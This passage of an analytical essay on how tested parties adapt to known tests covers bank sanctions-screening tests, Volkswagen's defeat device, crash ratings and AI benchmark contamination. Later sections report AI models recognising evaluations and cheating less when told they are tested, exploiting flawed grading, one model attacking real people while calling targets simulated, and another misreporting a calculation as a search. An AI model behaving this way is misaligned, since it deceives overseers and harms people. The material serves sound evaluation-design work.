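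These calculated figures depend on how cautious the company is. In the hidden test, the company doesn't know which answers count, so it removes the whole gap to be safe. If it accepted roughly an even chance of passing, it could remove only half the gap, as in the open test. For the reoffending data, it would then change about 78 of 2,778 answers, the same share as 39 of 1,389, so the chance of detection would fall back to 68%.

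A bank could cheat in a screening test by loosening the threshold for the whole file instead of choosing its answers one by one, since its staff never have to review the extra alerts. Hiding which names count wouldn't prevent this, but a separate limit on false alerts would make it harder. The check questions would still help because they depend on evidence from the live system.

### Designs for renewing a test

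Supervisors can combine several designs, each of which makes some comparison between scores less reliable:

| Design | What a firm can still tune to | Comparing firms | Comparing years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same file every year | Every case, after the first run | Fair only in the first year | Misleading, because firms remember the file |
| Published method, secret cases | The announced types of alteration | Fair if all firms get the same file on the same day | Fair if the cases are equally hard |
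| New cases each time | The announced types | As above | Less precise |
| Whole types held back | The announced types, but not the others | Fair if all firms get the same hidden types | Poor for the hidden part |
| Sample checked in live use | Very little | Poor, because samples are small | Poor, for the same reason |

#### Publishing the method and drawing new cases

A supervisor can publish the lists it tests, the types of alteration, the required format, the pass mark and how it counts a hit. This gives firms most of what the banks wanted from the Fed, and readers would also know whether a figure such as the FCA's 75% was a detection rate. After the test, the supervisor can also release the file, so that firms can challenge individual cases and researchers can look for errors. It then needs a new file for the next test. This takes little work for names, which a program can alter by the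 thousand, but much more for laundering schemes that experts write by hand.

Using new cases each year makes scores vary by chance from one year to the next. With 5,000 altered names, a score near the Swedish average has a margin of error of 1.3 percentage points, and the difference between two years' scores has a margin of about 1.9 points. A bank that goes from 64% to 65% may just have had easier names. For the same reason, all banks should get the same file on the same day.

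The new file may also be harder or easier as a whole. A supervisor can check this by running both files through its own screening system, with settings that never change. If that system finds 70% of the old names and 66% of the new ones, the new file is probably harder, and a bank whose score fell by four points may not have got worse. This check is approximate, because names that are hard for one system may be easy for another. Repeating some of the old names would be a more direct check, but the banks have already seen them.

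#### Holding back whole types of alteration

A firm can tune its system to the announced types even if the test cases are new. To measure this, the supervisor can announce some types and hold back others. A lower score on the hidden types does not prove tuning, because those types may just be harder. The same doubt applies to the results of Project Hertha, where detectors found fewer accounts for new typologies than for known ones.

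A crossover design can separate the two explanations. The supervisor randomly divides the banks into two similar groups. It tells group A to expect missing letters and swapped words, and group B to expect transliterations and joined words. It then tests both groups on all four. If banks find 80% of transliterated names when they expect them and 65% when they don't, the 15-point difference is the effect of the announcement, since the names are the same. The difference could still reflect narrow tuning or a real improvement in handling transliterations. Testing the banks on names from a different language or transliteration system would help to show which.

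With this design, a supervisor shouldn't compare the total scores of banks in different groups. It also has to use new hidden types in later years, so results on the hidden part can't be compared from year to year. Punishing a firm for failing on an unannounced type would raise the fairness objection again, and might lead firms to flag far too many names. A supervisor could avoid both problems by setting the pass mark on the announced types and using the hidden ones only to find weaknesses.

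#### Checking the test against live use

A few test records placed in the live system can show whether a bank's test score is believable, though they can't rank banks. The supervisor picks names at random from those the test copy found and checks whether the live system finds them too. Even one miss would show that the test copy had made the live system look better than it is.

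## Evidence that firms and models adapt to known tests

When supervisors test the same market again, scores usually go up. AML Analytics, which runs such tests for many regulators, reports large gains. The figures here are average detection rates, in per cent:

| Market | Exact names, first test | Exact names, retest | Manipulated names, first test | Manipulated names, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
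| South Africa, 2014 and 2017 | 83 | 93 | 70 | 89 |
| European regulator, 2022 and 2025 | 81 | 90 | 64 | 90 |

The European figures come from AML Analytics' *The regulatory case for repeat Thematic Reviews*, which doesn't name the regulator. It also reports that payment screening scores for manipulated names at a Caribbean regulator rose by 32% (apparently percentage points) between 2021 and 2022.

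The FCA also says that firms' results improved during its testing programme, for both exact and altered names. It doesn't say how much they improved or how many firms it tested twice. If it mostly tested new firms each year, the later ones may have learned from its September 2023 report on sanctions controls, or had more time to adjust to the 2022 sanctions.

AML Analytics has an obvious interest in these results, and the article with the European figures recommends a new review every two to three years. The company says it has tested over 1,700 systems at more than 1,000 institutions, but it publishes before-and-after scores from only three places. Its claim that such gains are typical may be true, but outsiders can't check it.

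### Three explanations for the gains

The banks' screening may really have improved. AML Analytics attributes the gains mainly to testing and feedback, which make firms review the vendor's default settings in their screening software. Many firms otherwise never look at these settings after installation, it says. This is plausible, since some of the faults supervisors found, such as a missing list, take very little work to fix. The Caribbean figures offer some further support. Over the review period, alerts per hit in customer screening fell by 29% for exact names and 42% for manipulated ones, whereas loosening thresholds alone would normally have raised them.

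Firms may also have got better at taking the test. A firm can buy a standard test file every month through AML Analytics' *Global Benchmark*, or build its own tests with the company's Sandbox product, and then adjust its software until its score goes up. Swift, the payment-messaging network, also offers testing and tuning together through *Automated, independent sanctions testing*, with a comparison against other institutions.

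Practice of this kind can be useful. AML Analytics alters names with more than 70 algorithms, and if these imitate the misspellings that banks meet, a system that learns to handle them has improved. It has been tuned to the test only if it gets no better at handling other alterations. Some practice, however, has no value outside the test. If the four Swedish banks that disputed the file format learned to split first and last names before uploading the next file, their scores could rise sharply without any change in their daily screening.

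Finally, the averages may cover different firms. AML Analytics doesn't say whether the same European institutions took part in 2022 and 2025. Suppose 20 firms averaged 64% in the first test and the five weakest, which averaged 30%, had closed or merged before the second. The other 15 would average about 75% even if none had changed anything. AML Analytics describes six institutions that took both tests, and five of them improved substantially on exact names, while their results on manipulated names varied widely.

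There is also no comparison group. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led to far more sanctions, which gave banks everywhere reason to spend more on screening over the next three years. Scores might have risen a good deal without any test. A regulator could measure the first test's effect by testing a random half of its firms in the first year and all of them in the third. If the firms left out of the first test scored as well in the third year as the others, the first test had little effect.

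### The subscribers who outscored Sweden's banks

Finansinspektionen set its results beside those of the 75 institutions that subscribed to its supplier's tests in April 2024. All figures are percentages:

| | Subscribers | Swedish sample |
|---|---|---|
| Customer screening, exact names found | 95.8 | 86.3 |
| Customer screening, manipulated names found | 89.5 | 63.9 |
| Payment screening, exact names found | 95.6 | 96.1 |
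| Payment screening, manipulated names found | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| Customer screening, unlisted names flagged | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| Payment screening, unlisted names flagged | 9.3 | 6.0 |

Neither practice nor the idea that better firms subscribe seems to explain the whole gap in the second row. Subscribers, who take such tests continuously, were almost 26 points ahead of other firms, most of which presumably do not. On payment screening, which subscribers can also practise, they were only one point ahead. Either explanation should have given subscribers a clear advantage on both tests.

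Much of the difference seems to come from something specific to customer screening in Sweden. Without the four banks that disputed the file format, the Swedish average would be about 72%, which leaves a gap of 17 points. The subscribers also flagged more unlisted names, so some probably used looser thresholds, which would raise detection in real use too.

The payment figures are not fully comparable either. Four Swedish banks did not take part in the payment test because they had no automated payment screening, and they may have been among the weaker banks. Finansinspektionen warned against firm conclusions because the subscribers are few, come from several countries and include firms other than banks.

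### Alterations that no firm has practised on

A supervisor could learn much more by including types of alteration that no test has used before, along with some banks that have never taken the test, to show how much harder the new types are. The figures below are invented:

| | Familiar alterations found | New alterations found |
|---|---|---|
| Banks new to the test | 64% | 55% |
| Experienced banks, if their matching improved generally | 90% | about 80% |
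| Experienced banks, if they only learned the familiar types | 90% | about 55% |

To tell whether the experienced banks were better to begin with, the supervisor needs each bank's score from its first test. New alterations can't show this, because a bank that was always good would also find most of them. AML Analytics must already have first-test scores for its subscribers. If it published average scores by how long firms had subscribed, separately for those that stayed and those that left, readers could see whether firms improve after joining or join with high scores.

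According to AML Analytics' *AMLA® to enhance AAT, Sandbox and Global Benchmark sanctions testing* (2026), firms could choose from a set of new alteration algorithms in Sandbox from 8 August 2026. Comparing firms' scores on the new algorithms in the first weeks with their scores on the old ones could have helped show whether they had adapted to the familiar tests. The company doesn't appear to have published any such scores. A regulator would get better evidence by using new algorithms in its own test before releasing them to subscribers.

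This method can't detect every kind of adaptation. If a bank loosens the thresholds in its test environment but not in its live system, its test copy will also find many of the new alterations, and the bank will appear to have improved generally. Two cases from the car industry show why a regulator needs different checks for cheating and for narrow but honest improvement.

### Volkswagen's engines and the untested passenger seat

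American regulators measured car emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and a driver following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen put software in its diesel cars that recognised this test. According to a notice the US Environmental Protection Agency issued in September 2015, the software did so using the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The car ran its emission controls in full during the test but reduced them on the road, where it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

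Researchers at West Virginia University had come across the problem by driving three diesel cars on real journeys with portable instruments that measured their exhaust. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met it in the laboratory. The third car, from a different maker, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the limit was achievable. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

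A more varied laboratory test might have exposed the software by chance, but Volkswagen could have programmed it to recognise the new test too. The comparison with ordinary driving worked because the software could not detect that the car was being tested.

In the crash-test case, carmakers adapted without deception. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, introduced a test in which only the driver's-side front corner of a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Many carmakers strengthened their cars, and ratings improved.

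In 2016 the IIHS crashed seven small SUVs on the passenger's side. All seven had been rated "good", the top rating, for the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a "good" rating on the passenger's side. Three would have rated "acceptable", two "marginal" and one, the Toyota RAV4, "poor". The barrier pushed 13 inches further into the RAV4's cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's.

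Drivers of these cars were safer, so the published rating was accurate for what it measured. The IIHS said it had even encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly. But assuming that the passenger had the same protection would have been a mistake. Visual inspection was not enough to tell, because some cars looked the same on both sides but performed differently.

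The IIHS responded by extending the test to the passenger side. It began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017, and 10 of the first 13 midsize cars tested earned a "good" rating. These cars were different models from the seven in the earlier study, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much effect announcing the new rating had.

A bank that adds rules for missing letters because the regulator tests for them has done what the carmakers did, and testing with new types of alteration will show how narrow the improvement is. The FCA warns of the same behaviour when it says that firms may optimise for its planted laundering schemes. A bank that changes its settings only for the day of the test is much closer to Volkswagen, and the supervisor has to examine the live system to catch it. The supervisor can't infer the motive from a difference between the tested and live systems, because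 the bank may have forgotten to copy an update from one to the other.

### AI benchmarks rebuilt with fresh questions

AI developers have adapted to known tests for as long as such tests have existed. Researchers can measure the result fairly directly by writing new questions by the same method as an old benchmark (a standard public test) and giving both versions to the same models. A model that has memorised or been tuned to the old questions will do worse on the new ones. Every model will also do worse if the new questions are harder, so researchers have to compare the difficulty of the two versions.

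#### Results up to 2024

The earliest large studies found little tuning to known tests. When Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new photographs for ImageNet in 2019, scores fell by 11 to 14 points, but developers' earlier gains carried over. A model that beat another by one point on the old photographs beat it by about 1.1 points on the new ones. If developers had merely tuned newer models to the old photographs, their lead would have shrunk on the new ones. A better explanation for the fall in scores is that the new photographs were slightly harder.

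In the same year, Roelofs and colleagues examined more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants submit predictions and see their scores on one part of the test data. The final ranking uses another part, whose scores are hidden until the end. Despite the many submissions, the researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting, which here means fitting predictions to the peculiarities of the first part.

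Language models brought a new problem because the huge amounts of internet text they learn from can include test questions and their answers. Developers call this contamination, and it can be unintentional. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote 1,205 new arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a public set of school-level questions. Some families of models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Models that were better at reproducing the old questions word for word tended to have larger gaps. The leading models of the time showed hardly any gap.

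#### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent results are mixed and depend heavily on how the researchers made the new questions. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) uses problems from a difficult mathematics competition for American and Canadian students. It changes the variables and constants in 100 of them, so that the solution method stays the same but a memorised answer would be wrong. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model tested, scored 41.9% on the originals and 19.6 points lower on the altered versions. The other 18 models also did worse on the altered versions, ten of them by a clear margin. Since the changes barely affect the difficulty, memorisation is the most likely cause of most of the fall.

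A comparison in software engineering found an equally large drop that is harder to interpret. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in public software. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) introduces a similar test built from newer bugs. One agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fixed about 43% of the bugs in the old test and 19% in the new one. But the new test draws on 93 software projects, compared with 12 for the old one, so some of the drop may be due to unfamiliar or more difficult projects.

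*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) tested models' memory separately. The researchers gave models the description of a fault without the software's code and asked which file contained the fault. The best result was 76% for projects in the benchmark and 53% for other projects. Models can guess some file names from a description, but that ability alone shouldn't make them so much more accurate on projects in the benchmark.

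In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified. It had found that all the leading models it checked could reproduce some of the official fixes or task details from memory, which inflated their scores. It also found that many of the hardest tasks had faulty grading that rejected correct solutions, which lowered scores. As a result, a change of a point or two meant very little by then.

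A recent result on FrontierMath also showed no sign of overfitting. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems owned mostly by OpenAI, which commissioned it from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI can see 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest section, and Epoch withholds the other 20. In January 2026, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of the 28 visible problems (18%) and 10 of the 20 hidden ones (50%). Tuning to the visible problems would have produced the opposite pattern. The hidden problems may happen to suit the model better, and with so few problems, tuning could still have given it a small advantage, but a large one is unlikely.

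In sanctions screening, a supervisor could likewise release half of its test file, keep the other half hidden, and publish separate scores for each. With 2,500 randomly assigned names in each half and a detection rate of about 64%, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 2.7 percentage points.

### Models that recognise an artificial scenario

Contamination requires a model to have already seen the questions or very similar ones, but a language model can also recognise a completely new test as a test. The names may be too tidy, the documents too short, or the chance to misbehave too convenient. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources and asked which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

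Everything in a scenario is part of a language model's input, so signs that the scenario is invented can affect what the model does. Training can unintentionally strengthen this effect. If a developer mostly rewards good behaviour in artificial scenarios, the model may learn to behave well when a scenario looks artificial. It would then act rather like Volkswagen's software, although nobody would have programmed it to do so.

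A name matcher returns the same similarity score for the same two names in a test as in live use, unless someone changes its settings or adds code that recognises the test file. Supervisors of sanctions screening can therefore concentrate on what the bank does. If a bank uses a language model to review alerts or answer customers, supervisors also face the problem that the model itself may behave differently in a test.

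#### How often models think of it

In some tests, the newest models almost always consider whether they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 also reports the figure in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

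A model that considers whether it is in a test hasn't necessarily concluded that it is, and it may act the same either way. There is no figure for how often the model has the same thought in ordinary use. If it did so in 90% of real tasks, the thought would hardly distinguish tests from real use, but if it did so in only 2%, a model that acted on the thought could behave very differently for a regulator than for a customer.

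*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 60% on Neo Research's measure, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). This figure and AISI's 96% come from different tests, so they don't show which model is more aware.

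#### Whether it changes what they do

Anthropic tries to measure when a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. An investigator with tools that read the model's internal activity reviews each transcript of an automated test, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the signs of test awareness are connected to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic said little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema's complaint seems justified, since readers can't tell from the 43% alone whether to adjust the test results up or down.

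*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that measured the effect of telling a model it is being tested. The experiment used a task that tempts the model to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Runs with a shortcut, no extra line | Runs with a shortcut, extra line |
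|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The extra line barely changed the older model's behavior. The newer model cheated about a fifth as often with the line as without it. Even the 34% figure may underestimate how often it cheats in real use, because the model could have treated some of the runs without the line as tests.

peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on a whole set of such tempting tasks, where it cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, Opus 5.5. On an ordinary programming task whose marking had an accidental weakness, Fable 5.2 exploited the weakness anyway. peralice's impression was that the two models lie and exploit poor marking to a similar extent, and that Fable 5.2 is mainly better at avoiding the obvious traps. A regulator that relied on the traps would have ranked it well ahead. This was a couple of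 days' work, with the extra line tested on only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

A larger study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found an error in the opposite direction. It compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. In each situation, a model working on a long task came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in real use. A regulator with only the test scores would have underestimated how safe these models were.

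The models' mistaken ideas about the test's purpose may explain this. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. A model might believe, for example, that the test measures persistence, and so push past a restriction it would respect for a real user. When Hsu and Arnesen changed the instructions, telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose raised its score substantially and telling it a wrong one lowered it.

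This result may differ from peralice's, in which one line about a benchmark greatly reduced cheating, because that line also said that the benchmark measured behaviour, which nearly reveals the test's purpose. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so this is only a possible explanation. A regulator could check it with little effort for any system it examines by running some scenarios in three versions: one as written, one with a note that it is a test, and one that also states what the test measures. If the results barely differ, the system's ability to recognise tests is less of a worry.

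Models can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI test of hacking skills in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in replications of the incident, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper therefore advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the scenario as a simulation. A firm does not explain away a poor result by saying that the model knew it was being tested.

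#### Test cases from real use

The most direct way to make a test look real is to build it from real use. In a method it described in December 2025, OpenAI took users' ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, deleted the last reply and had a newer model write another. Statements that the model might be in a test appeared much less often than in invented scenarios. The method also revealed a fault that nobody had thought to test for, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator but presented the result as if it had searched for something.

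A financial supervisor could do the same with a bank's chatbot. The bank would supply real conversations, such as those about missed loan payments, and the supervisor would have the current version of the chatbot rewrite the last reply in each. The test would not use a simulated customer, whose messages might reveal to the chatbot that it was being tested. The conversations remain personal data unless the bank can anonymise them properly, so the supervisor would probably have to run the test on the bank's premises.

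Replacing only the last reply in a real conversation doesn't show what the customer would have said next, and an agent that sends payments or changes records can't safely repeat its actions on real accounts. The bank would have to copy the accounts into a test environment, where a missing transaction or a frozen clock could again reveal the test. Real use also contains few of the situations that worry supervisors most, such as a customer in danger. Someone would have to write those cases, and could make them less conspicuous by changing a few details of a real conversation instead of inventing a whole one.
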